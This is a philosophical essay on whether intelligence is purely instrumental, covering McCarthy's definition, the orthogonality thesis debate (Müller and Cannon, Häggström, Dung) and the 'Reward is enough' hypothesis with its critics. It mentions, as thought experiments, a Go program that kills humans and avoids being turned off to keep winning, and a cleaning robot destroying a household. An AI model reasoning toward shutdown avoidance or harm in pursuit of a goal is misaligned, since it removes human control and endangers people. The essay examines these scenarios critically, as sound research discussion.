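Some of this is arithmetic that applies a rule. But replacing equal shares with equal shares after costs changed the rule itself, and the sisters had a reason for changing it. They had to work out what they meant by "a fair division" before it picked out any particular sum, so they weren't just looking for a more efficient way to reach a goal they had already specified. The change wasn't arbitrary, because they could connect it with other things they cared about. If Ruth had proposed giving more to the taller sister, neither of them could have made such a connection.

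The example suggests a way out of Hume's dilemma. According to Petersen, people correct a vague end by the standard of overall coherence among their aims and beliefs, which has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. A follower of Hume might reply that coherence is then the real final goal. Petersen partly accepts this, but adds that no agent could seek coherence for its own sake without wanting anything else.

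A better reply for Hume is that the sisters already had a definite conception of fairness and were only discovering it. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to realize whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. As the machine learns about the writer, its guesses about the contents improve, but its goal never changes. If the sisters' conception of fairness was likewise fixed beforehand, their discussion was a factual inquiry into what they wanted, and Hume could accept it. But it is hard to believe that either sister had a settled view about the rent before it came up, and more natural to think that the discussion partly determined what their goal became. This is difficult to prove, because a readiness to accept certain arguments can look just like a hidden preference.

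On either account, the sisters needed to notice what was relevant, test a rule against a case and see what else the rule implied. Someone who could do none of this would be less intelligent in any ordinary sense. McCarthy's definition can include this skill, since dividing an inheritance fairly is a goal in the world like any other. But it can't so easily include a measure of success. The ability to achieve goals is easy to compare when everyone knows beforehand what would count as achieving them, though here the sisters had to work that out as they went.

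### Whether instrumental reason can stand alone

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997) that a purely instrumental view of reason undermines itself. Its only rule is to take the necessary means to one's ends, and a rule must be possible to break. Suppose a man says he wants to learn Portuguese but never opens the textbook. If his ends are simply whatever he is most moved to pursue, then learning Portuguese was never one of them, and he has broken no rule. He has broken the rule only if he is committed to learning Portuguese even on evenings when he would rather do something else. Korsgaard argued that such a commitment involves taking the end to be worth pursuing, so the rule about means depends on standards for ends.

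Sutton's observer, who attributes goals by looking at outcomes, faces a version of the same problem. If the observer always picks the goal that best fits what a system brings about, no system will ever count as incompetent. In reinforcement learning, the reward provides a separate standard, by which a robot that keeps falling over is failing. Korsgaard could answer that this standard belongs to the designer and gives the robot no reason to do anything. That seems right, but McCarthy's definition is about what a system can do, not what it has reason to do. Her argument is much more damaging to the idea that rationality consists only of instrumental reasoning than it is to his definition.

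Korsgaard also hoped to show that a consistent agent is committed to morality. Petersen recounts Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximize suffering. If Gibbard is right, the kind of reasoning the sisters did can improve a set of ends without making it decent.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked instrumental reason from inside McCarthy's field. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. He thought that people who rely on calculation alone turn real conflicts between values into technical problems and stop noticing the conflicts. One of his targets was McCarthy,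 who by Weizenbaum's account had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book".

A judge applying a phrase like "reasonable care" makes a vague end specific, much as the sisters did, and Weizenbaum did not show that no computer could do the same. His main claim was the moral one that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can, and this does not affect how intelligence is defined. His worry about habits of thought is more relevant. If people call only the search for means intelligent, they may come to treat the choice of ends as a matter of taste that careful thinking cannot improve. That would be a bad effect of the definition, but it would not show that the definition is false.

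### Two notions of intelligence in the argument about AI risk

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a well-known argument about AI depends on confusing the two abilities. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, and its conclusion is that superintelligent AI could end humanity. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but the first is then about general intelligence, meaning the human kind and more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

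Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of intelligence throughout doesn't help either. If intelligence is general throughout, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them, so a mind that surpassed people in almost everything should be able to do so too. If intelligence is instrumental throughout, the first premise looks doubtful, because a program can play superhuman chess and threaten nobody as long as it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it has to consider more than the game and realize, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this would not also ask whether winning matters. In the usual story, a superintelligent Go program realizes that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find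 it arbitrary to allow the first thought and exclude the second.

They illustrate general intelligence by contrasting a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general's end is always to win the war, so she is still reasoning about means. She would illustrate their point only if she asked whether the war was worth fighting.

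In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal but would rarely have a reason to change it. Suppose a machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping its current goal will nearly always produce more. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no motivation to act on them. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals, but it need not be independent of skill in moral reasoning.

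This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, because the machine can have every thought on Müller and Cannon's list and be motivated by only some of them. It also shows that "reasoning about which goals to have" covers both skill at working out which ends are worth having or what a vague end requires, and letting the conclusions govern one's own conduct. A person can have the skill and still live badly. Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence includes the skill, but their objection to the risk argument also needs the conclusions to govern what the machine does.

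Michael Cannon invited criticism of the paper in an online discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. One reader offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. This is a mathematically defined agent that maximizes a given reward in a very wide range of environments, though it would need far too much computation to build. The reader argued that it is plainly superintelligent and that its goal never changes. Another reader answered that AIXI keeps its goal only because it cannot reason about goals. This inability would not lower an agent's score on a measure like Legg and Hutter's, and the two sides disagree about whether it should. The second reader's claim needs qualifying, though, because an ideal predictor could predict what a group of moral philosophers would conclude after a long discussion. In one sense it would have their skill, but it could not apply the results to its own reward.

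Since people do seem to revise their final goals, the defenders have to explain why a machine would be different. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are a problem for this suggestion. His better suggestion is that people and machines may differ because training can fix a machine's goals by a process separate from its reasoning. Häggström thinks that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion about what our final goals are, but he concedes that people may not have any. If people have no final goals, there is nothing to be confused about, and the sisters' kind of reasoning is the normal case.

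If there are objective moral truths, an agent that judges a goal bad might also give it up. Häggström points out that any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover these truths, and that knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. He is skeptical, but does not rule it out. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41 percent toward internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments motivate those who make them. He argues that even strong internalism would not guarantee good behavior. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude only that it had not made a sincere moral judgment.

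### Defending McCarthy's definition

A defender of McCarthy's definition can say that revising an end is always a means to some higher end, and often it is. Bostrom observes that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a bargain. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer unless it takes up ecosystem preservation, and offers it a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximizer changes its goal because doing so produces more paperclips. In the Toronto discussion that Taha describes, Sutton and Haas suggested that a "rational intelligence" might set goals that bring no immediate reward but serve a longer-term purpose. If that purpose is more reward in the long run, setting such goals is also instrumental reasoning.

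The defense risks becoming empty when applied to final goals. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer could not come to see that something else was worth more. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal must always have been something like making paperclips until a worthier aim turned up. The same could be said of any change of mind, so none could count as evidence against the defense. Häggström acknowledges some circularity, because his answer assumes that stable final goals of the usual kind are possible.

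The higher end also has to be definite enough to guide a choice. Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision theory, had to choose between staying at Columbia and accepting an offer from Harvard. He and his wife weighted ten objectives and scored each option on them. Petersen illustrates the difficulty with three objectives and made-up scores.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
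|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Once the weights are fixed, the choice is a calculation. The hard part is deciding between the two sets of weights. Saying that the higher goal is happiness doesn't help, because the weights are part of what happiness would mean for the Raiffas. After doing the calculation, they acted for a week as if they had decided, to see how they slept. Some values may not be comparable on a single scale, which would limit what one reward can express.

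A defender can instead identify the higher end with a signal in the brain that settles such questions. This makes the claim definite, and researchers can look for the signal. But the defender then concedes that the highest end is a fact about how the agent works, not something the agent could have good reasons to adopt or reject. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) raises the same issue. Yamada supports the idea that maximizing value can produce diverse intellectual abilities, but also requires a strongly autonomous system to be able to rebuild its own values and goals. These positions are compatible if a fixed standard governs the rebuilding, but if the system can rebuild that standard too, it is unclear what it is maximizing.

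A different defense accepts that reasoning about ends is valuable but calls it wisdom, not intelligence. Ordinary speech gives this some support, since people readily describe a master criminal as intelligent and would more naturally call the string collector foolish than dim. The defense works well for caring about the right things, which Aristotle also thought took more than cleverness. But the skill the sisters used consists of the same noticing, comparing and inferring that everyone counts as intelligence in chess or medicine. So the defender has to give up the idea that intelligent thought is only ever about means, but can still claim that having good ends is something beyond intelligence.

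Ends and abilities may also be linked in fact, even if not by definition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the sharp separation between intelligence and values, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This argument concerns how intelligence arose in animals and doesn't show that a machine with other values must be less able. Training can make a system excellent at maximizing almost any reward in a video game, but Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also train the ability to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world, which nobody has shown. If only some rewards could, intelligence would limit which goals go with it, even if the definition does not mention this.

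The hardest defense to refute is that the definition is a stipulation for engineers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes four possible aims for the field, taken from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. McCarthy's definition suits the last of these, and a researcher is free to adopt it. Bostrom gives a good reason to do so, which is that instrumental skill matters most for predicting what a powerful system would do, however philosophers define rationality.

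Engineers' instructions are still full of vague goals. Petersen points out that even "maximize paperclips" doesn't settle whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometers long, or clips in a world with no paper left to hold. A machine that can't work out what such an instruction requires will be less useful, so engineers have a practical reason to want skill at specifying goals too. Even if a stipulated definition of intelligence is useful, it may not capture everything that people mean by the word. "Reward is enough" (2021) needs more than a stipulated definition to support its claim, because it sets out to explain abilities that people already recognize as intelligent.

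## The argument of "Reward is enough"

"Reward is enough", which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, tries to explain abilities such as perception, language, social intelligence and imitation. Researchers had usually treated each ability as a separate problem with its own goal. For vision the goal might be to label objects in photographs, and for language it might be to parse sentences or predict the next word. Silver and his co-authors proposed that a single goal, maximizing reward, could account for all these abilities.

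"Reward is enough" hypothesises that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent that acts in its environment (quoted in Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *Scalar reward is not enough*). On this view, which the paper calls the reward-is-enough hypothesis, these abilities are means to gaining reward. A squirrel, for example, has a memory because remembering helps it eat.

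The word "enough" is easy to misread. In the AIhub conversation, Hanson asked Sutton whether the paper should have covered how an agent builds models of the world. Sutton answered that it couldn't, because reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". An agent may well need a model, a memory and a lot of computation to get its reward. The hypothesis is only that nobody has to give it an extra goal of getting them. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. That title would at least have made clear that the environment matters as much as the reward.

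### Two neighboring claims

In a footnote, Silver and his co-authors distinguish their reward-is-enough hypothesis from Sutton's older reward hypothesis. Sutton's is about which goals a reward can express, while theirs is about which abilities arise when an agent pursues any one of those goals. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish the two, and their mathematical results are about Sutton's hypothesis.

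Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Even if there were a goal that no reward could express, a squirrel that maximizes the food it eats would still need to remember where it buried its nuts. Conversely, rewards might be able to express every goal, yet an agent alone in an empty room, with a reward of 1 for each press of a lever, could get all the reward there is by pressing continually, which would take hardly any intelligence.

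The paper also conjectures that intelligence "could emerge in practice from sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agents" (quoted in Alexander, 2021, *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*). This goes further than the hypothesis. The squirrel's abilities could all serve its reward even if evolution had built them all in and the squirrel learned nothing, or if a machine would need a million years of practice to acquire them. The conjecture makes the paper a proposal for how to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, as well as an account of what intelligence is for.

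### The argument from demand

The main argument starts from what an environment demands of anyone who wants to do well in it. Put in steps, and following the passages that TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) quotes, it goes like this:

1. The natural world is so complex that an agent needs many sophisticated abilities to succeed in it. The same is presumably true of the environments that artificial agents will face.
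2. Reward measures success, so in such an environment the highest reward depends on having those abilities.
3. Therefore "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities".
4. The single goal of maximizing reward therefore already includes, implicitly, the goals of perceiving, remembering, planning and so on.
5. So one can understand the abilities as serving that single goal.

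The paper's first example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or the absence of hunger. To keep hunger down, the squirrel needs perception to pick out good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to hide them and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about where the nuts are, so that other animals don't steal them.

To illustrate the demand with made-up numbers, suppose a squirrel buries 100 nuts, and rivals that watch it steal 40 unless it misleads them by pretending to bury nuts elsewhere. It recovers 90 percent of the remaining nuts if it remembers where they are and 50 percent if it has to search by smell.

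| Nuts recovered | Doesn't bluff | Bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by smell | 30 | 50 |
| Remembers the places | 54 | 90 |

Only a squirrel that both remembers and bluffs gets the highest reward, although nobody gave it the goal of remembering or bluffing well. The result depends on the environment. If there were no rivals, bluffing would add nothing, and if nuts grew all year, the squirrel could do without either ability. The result also depends on the assumption that the agent maximises reward. A squirrel that remembers but can't bluff recovers 54 nuts, which may be enough to survive the winter. For agents that merely do well, the argument shows that the missing abilities would increase their reward, not that they must have them.

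The blogger tkukurin (2021), in *Reward is enough*, objects that these abilities look distinct only because Silver and his co-authors named them separately, and that one could just as well speak of a single ability to judge the usefulness of nuts. Silver and his co-authors can accept most of this. The caption to their main illustration describes the abilities as a projection from the agent's stream of experience, so they are different ways of describing one course of behavior, and the hypothesis doesn't require the brain to contain a separate part for each.

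"Reward is enough" also argues that a single goal gives a better explanation of abilities. A researcher who studies vision as a classification problem can describe what an animal does when it tells crocodiles from logs. The reward explains why the animal has that ability, since animals without it get eaten. A single goal may also explain how abilities fit together. According to the McGill slides, earlier work on Go used pattern recognition for the shapes of stones, local search for tactics and a branch of game theory for endgames, whereas AlphaGo had only the goal of winning and learned all of these skills in a form that worked together.

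### The kitchen robot and the pebble collector

The second example is a robot whose reward measures the cleanliness of a kitchen, as judged by a person who occasionally inspects it. The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them and remember where they go. Silver and his co-authors add that it would need language to predict messes from conversation in the house, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

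Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that a robot could also maximize cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. This is partly beside the point, since the hypothesis is about abilities, not good conduct, and a robot that could overpower a household and escape the consequences would be very capable. But such a robot would have no use for the skill of encouraging children to be tidy. So the robot's abilities depend not only on the reward but also on which ways of getting it the environment leaves open, and which of those is easiest. *Reward is enough* allows for this by saying that the robot must "presumably" have the abilities on the paper's list.

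"Reward is enough" argues that in a rich enough environment, almost any simple reward might lead to general intelligence. Its example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent first needs to recognize pebbles, pick them up and find its way to beaches. It can collect more if it understands how waves and tides move pebbles, and more again if it uses vehicles or persuades people to help. Eventually it might quarry stone and shape new pebbles, invent technology for the purpose, or found a corporation.

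The example works partly because the reward has no ceiling. A squirrel can eat its fill, and in a mild climate it could do so without much thought, but there are always more pebbles to collect. An agent that could earn at most ten pebbles' worth of reward a day would have no reason to found a corporation. If an agent received a reward of 1 at every step whatever it did, all behavior would be equally good and the agent would need no particular ability. The McGill slides therefore limit the claim to *many* simple rewards in *many* environments, and describe most of the environments researchers use as "definitely NOT rich enough".

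Vamplew and colleagues point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximizer. Neither machine has to evaluate whether its goal is worth pursuing, but the pebble collector would still need some understanding of people's goals. To persuade someone to spend a day gathering pebbles on the beach, it would have to work out what that person cared about.

### Language, social intelligence and general intelligence

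The longest part of the paper applies the argument to one ability after another. For each, "Reward is enough" describes how researchers usually define the problem, lists aspects of the ability that this definition leaves out, and argues that an agent maximizing reward in a rich environment would need those aspects too.

When "Reward is enough" appeared, researchers usually treated language as the problem of predicting the next word in a large collection of text. "Reward is enough" acknowledged that this approach had brought major advances, but expressed doubt that it would produce the full range of linguistic abilities. Hongzheng Wang's slide review of the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, lists the reasons. People use language together with sight and action, as when two people discuss the best way to peel a piece of fruit. They speak for a purpose, and what they say has consequences.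 What is useful to say depends on the speaker's situation. And in a rich environment, so many unforeseen things can happen that no collection of text will contain the right words for all of them.

Silver and his co-authors therefore treat speaking as a kind of action and listening as a kind of observation. A sentence is a complicated sequence of actions that an agent chooses in response to a complicated sequence of observations, to influence other agents and so obtain more reward. On this account, a child who gets a blanket by saying "I'm cold" needs grammar and vocabulary for the same reason that the squirrel needs a memory. Language models have become far more capable since 2021, but their success doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough, because developers now also train them with rewards.

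Researchers often define social intelligence using a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Silver and his co-authors instead consider a single agent, for whom everyone else is part of the environment. An agent that can anticipate and influence others will usually get more reward, so an agent needs social intelligence in an environment that contains people or animals.

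"Reward is enough" argues that maximizing reward against actual opponents can give better results than an equilibrium, because real opponents make mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. A player who always chooses paper then wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 per game if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The opponent may notice, so the player also has to predict when that will happen, which takes even more social intelligence.

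The other reason "Reward is enough" gives is that a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. If two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a film, going to either one together is an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one they reach. But for an agent that faces a particular friend with particular habits, the highest reward it can expect is a single number.

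The neuroscientist and philosopher Patricia Churchland told TechTalks that she tended to see the paper as a milestone. But she thought this part concentrated too much on personal gain, since mammals and birds put themselves in great danger to protect their young. She suggested that the reward should cover "me-and-mine", and she expected the hypothesis to be easy to adapt. It is, because the formalism does not require a reward to be selfish. A parent's reward can depend on whether its offspring are safe.

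General intelligence is the ability to achieve a variety of goals in different contexts. Legg and Hutter captured this variety by averaging over many environments, whereas Silver and his co-authors placed it within one environment with one reward. An animal that pursues only food or reproduction still has to forage, fight and flee, and each of these is a subgoal with its own requirements. Similarly, a robot in the human world rewarded only for keeping its battery charged might have to earn money, make repairs and stay on good terms with whoever owned the power supply. If so, a single reward would be enough for general intelligence, provided the agent's experience was varied enough.

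This also explains why different agents would be intelligent in different ways. "Reward is enough" predicts that artificial agents with other rewards and surroundings will develop abilities that no animal has, such as navigating by laser or communicating by email.

The paper deals with the remaining abilities in the same way. Perception in real life includes feeling for the keys in one's pocket and deciding whether turning one's head is worth the time, neither of which comes up in a test of labeling photographs. An agent has to generalize because familiar elements keep appearing in new combinations in its one environment. Imitation includes copying a teacher's movements, learning what to avoid from another agent's mistakes, and learning from events that involve no other agent, as when a tree that has fallen across a stream gives someone the idea of a bridge.

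### Why other objectives seem insufficient

If some other objective were also enough for intelligence, the hypothesis could still be true, but it would be much less interesting. Silver and his co-authors therefore consider the main alternatives.

In supervised learning, a system learns behavior that suits its teacher's goals and surroundings, which may differ from its own. Unsupervised learning and prediction can find patterns in observations, but they don't by themselves provide a principle for choosing actions. "Reward is enough" makes a similar objection to minimizing free energy or surprise, which it argues can't be directed toward a specific goal. The McGill slides add that the world may be too complicated to model in full, so an agent needs goals to decide which parts are worth modeling.

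Cotton (2023), in *Reward is Enough for Collective Artificial Intelligence*, finds this dismissal of prediction glib. He argues that if someone can predict how long a driver will take through the Lincoln Tunnel and how long by another route, the decision is easy, so the difficult and open-ended part was the prediction. Prediction may be nearly all of what is difficult about reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. The predicted times settle the choice only for a driver who wants to arrive sooner, and someone who wanted to see the river would choose differently.

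Learning offline, from a large fixed dataset, fails for a different reason. "Reward is enough" argues that the world will always be larger and richer than any dataset, and that an agent has to act and see the results to find out what matters for its own goal. Silver and Sutton returned to this theme in 2025, writing that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

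Evolution is the most awkward alternative because it did produce intelligence. "Reward is enough" treats it as a special case of its own idea, calling reproductive success "one possible reward signal that has driven the emergence of natural intelligence" (quoted by Glukhov). Artificial agents can have many other goals, and engineers need not rely on mutation and crossover (the mixing of parents' genes) to pursue them. But although evolution selects for reproductive success, an individual squirrel need not receive it as a reward in the reinforcement learning sense, and the squirrel in the paper's main example maximizes satiation instead.

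### From maximizing reward to learning to do so

The argument so far applies to any agent that maximizes reward, however it came to do so. To extend it to learning, Silver and his co-authors reason that if an agent can keep adjusting its behavior to get more reward, it must eventually develop whatever abilities it repeatedly needs in its environment. They think learning from interaction is the most natural way to maximize reward, and perhaps the only feasible way in very complex environments, because no designer could foresee everything an agent will need to know.

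"Reward is enough" argues that a single number can teach an agent so much because the agent learns a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. In chess, every reward is 0 until the game ends. A learning program first discovers that certain positions come just before a win and raises its estimate of their value. It can then learn from any move that leads to one of those positions, without waiting for the end of the game, and later from the moves that lead to those moves. Eventually the one reward at the end of the game gives the program a signal at nearly every move.

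"Reward is enough" accepts that some knowledge must be innate. A young antelope would be killed before it could learn by trial and error to flee from lions, so it must know how to flee from birth. The paper uses "knowledge" to mean any information inside the agent. A reward-maximizing agent will have innate knowledge wherever its environment requires it, from evolution in the case of animals and from designers in the case of machines. But innate knowledge is limited, because the agent can store only so much and useful knowledge is difficult to build in beforehand. When there is more to know than the agent can hold, what it knows has to depend on its own experience, so it has to learn.

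"Reward is enough" also offers no "theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning agents", meaning no guarantee about how much experience a learner will need. How fast and how fully the abilities emerge depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions that designers build into it. A good agent might need algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. This is a large concession. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat told TechTalks that with unlimited time trial and error might indeed be enough, but so might monkeys at typewriters. His comparison ignores the fact that learners, unlike the monkeys, improve on what has worked before. It is still a fair criticism of the word "ultimately", because a promise that abilities will ultimately appear is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know how long that will take.

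Alexander reads the paper as reasoning by induction from six abilities to all of them, and proposes a seventh as a test, the ability to design reinforcement learning agents. A defender could use the argument from demand and say that the pebble collector would surely collect more if it could build good pebble-collecting machines, so its environment already rewards this ability. Alexander anticipates this kind of answer and replies that a clever enough agent might find a way to get the reward without the design work. His reply also applies to the paper's six abilities. To show that an environment demands language, for example, a defender must show that no strategy without language does as well, and in complex environments nobody can check every strategy.

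Silver and his co-authors ran no new experiments. Apart from hypothetical examples, their evidence consists of earlier results in which agents trained with rewards acquired broader skills than expected: AlphaZero in chess and Go, programs that learned to play Atari video games, and robots that learned to handle objects. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Roitblat complains that they support their thesis by repeatedly asserting that known solutions are consistent with it, which is close to the charge of circularity. The complaint is largely justified for the hypothetical examples. The squirrel example shows how a single reward could call for perception, memory and deceit, but only observation of squirrels can establish how much each adds to the number of nuts they eat.

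## Whether the reward-is-enough hypothesis can be tested

Squirrels never come back for some of the nuts they bury. This looks like a failure to maximize food, but a defender of the hypothesis can explain it in several ways. The extra nuts may be insurance against theft. A better memory might need a larger brain that used more food than it saved. Or the squirrel's reward may include something besides food. Any of these could be true, but if such an explanation is always available, nothing a squirrel does could count against the hypothesis.

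Critics therefore argue that the hypothesis is false if the reward is specified and empty if it isn't. Glukhov uses "economic man", the imaginary person in economic theory who always pursues wealth by the most effective means, as an example. A typical innovator can expect to gain very little, or even lose slightly, because other people get most of the benefit. Many criminals would have earned more over their lives in legal work. If the reward is money, neither group is maximizing it. An economist can add a sense of calling to the innovator's reward, but Glukhov doubts that anyone could then identify what innovators are maximizing.

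"Reward is enough" doesn't claim that people maximize money, so these cases don't refute it. They also don't show whether people are pursuing something other than money or pursuing money badly. A founder who overestimates her chances, for example, may be trying to maximize her income. But explaining her behavior as a mistake makes the hypothesis even harder to test, because its defenders can then change the beliefs they attribute to her as well as the reward.

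### A reward for any behavior

The charge of emptiness has a short proof. Take any deterministic policy π, meaning one that picks a single action π(h) for each history h. Then define the reward for taking action a after history h as

R(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy π gets a reward of 1 at every step. No agent can get more than that at any step, so π is optimal. This holds for any policy, whether it plays chess like a world champion or repeatedly drives a robot into the same wall. With a discount rate of 0.9, the return from following π is 10. An agent that departs from π once, at the third step, loses 0.81 and gets 9.19.

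If the policy chooses at random, a reward of 1 for every action it might take still makes it optimal, although other policies are optimal too. The reward in this proof may depend on the whole history. Other theorems address which goals a Markov reward can express.

A constant reward, such as zero at every step, makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) faced this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* when they tried to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. They found that many different rewards can fit the same behavior, and suggested choosing one that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this choice excludes trivial solutions such as the zero reward. The rule helps an engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert, but it doesn't establish that the expert was maximizing the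 reward the rule selects.

Silver and his co-authors concede that a specially chosen reward can encode any behavior. Their hypothesis is meant to be "much stronger", proposing that intelligence will arise implicitly from the pursuit of any one of many practical goals. If an engineer rewards a machine for each object it identifies, the machine will unsurprisingly learn to identify objects. It would be much more informative if the machine learned this when rewarded only for obtaining food.

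The hypothesis therefore runs together three claims:

- **The fitting claim:** for any intelligent behavior, there is some reward that it maximizes.
- **The demand claim:** in a rich enough world, an agent needs general abilities to maximize most simple rewards.
- **The learning claim:** agents can acquire those abilities by trial and error.

The claim that some reward can be fitted to any behavior is true, at least for behavior that a policy can describe, and no observation could refute it. But we learn nothing about intelligence from it, because it is equally true of a robot that keeps hitting a wall.

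Roitblat argues in TechTalks that the whole hypothesis is circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximization of reward. He compares this to the student in Molière's play who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive" property. The objection works against the fitting claim and against any attempt to derive the hypothesis from McCarthy's definition alone. It doesn't work against the demand claim, because the definitions of food and memory don't guarantee that a squirrel needs a memory to eat, and in some worlds it wouldn't.

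### Chomsky's case against Skinner

Psychologists had already had much the same argument about the law of effect, the principle that an action becomes more frequent when a reinforcer, such as food, follows it. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner, who studied rats that pressed a bar for food pellets, defined a reinforcer as any stimulus that makes the action it follows more frequent. He extended his account to language in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky objected that this definition makes the law a tautology, because a stimulus that failed to make an action more frequent would not count as a reinforcer.

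Chomsky also argued that Skinner's terms had a clear meaning only in the laboratory. They applied to almost nothing about language if taken literally, and were no more scientific than everyday speech if taken loosely. On Skinner's account, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. The person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. Skinner could always name a property that controlled the remark, but only after hearing it. He treated reinforcement just as loosely, and allowed that a writer's reinforcement might come from readers centuries later. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" meant only that X wants, likes or wishes for Y.

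Roitblat and Glukhov both think that "Reward is enough" repeats Skinner's mistake. This criticism is unfair in one respect when applied to machines, because an engineer usually specifies how to compute the reward before training starts. The word "reward" therefore keeps its literal meaning however complicated the resulting behavior is. The comparison with Skinner is much closer when the paper discusses people. It mentions politicians who learn to tailor their language to win votes, but votes are presumably only part of what a politician wants. In the AIhub conversation, Sutton admitted that "we don't know what our rewards are" and suggested that they probably include understanding the world for its own sake. Until someone can identify these rewards independently, the claim that human language serves them is open to Chomsky's objection.

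Silver and his co-authors reply that reinforcement learning differs from behaviorism because it lets an agent construct and use internal state, such as a memory. Glukhov correctly answers that even radical behaviorists accepted internal states, and quotes Skinner to show it. Silver's reply still has some force against Chomsky's complaint that Skinner treated the speaker's own contribution as trivial. Chomsky argued that predicting what a complex organism will do normally requires knowing how it processes information, and reinforcement learning researchers do study this processing. But internal state does not resolve the complaint about reinforcement, since an observer can invent a reward after the fact just as easily when the agent has an excellent memory.

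Some of Chomsky's other objections were factual, so evidence can settle them, unlike claims about a reward that an observer is free to choose afterward. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* recounts that he doubted that parents shape their children's speech slowly and carefully. He also argued that some regularities of grammar, such as the connection between statements and questions, can't be discovered from the surface of language alone.

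### Testing a reward in new situations

Nine years before Chomsky's review, the psychologist Paul Meehl suggested a way to avoid the circularity in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). He imagined a Martian, who has never wanted anything, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat learns to turn right nearly every time. Turning right brings it closer to a green wall, the North Pole, a dynamo across the campus and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns. The table shows what each of three hypotheses about the reward predicts when he moves the seeds.

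| Possible reward | Seeds on the right | Seeds on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for turning right | Turns right | Turns right |
| 1 for reaching the seeds | Turns right | Turns left |
| Always 0 | Either | Either |

All three rewards are consistent with what the rat did at first, but only the reward for reaching the seeds predicts that the rat will learn to turn left. The reward for turning right, which is the kind used in the proof, is given for the habit itself, so it doesn't help predict when the habit will change.

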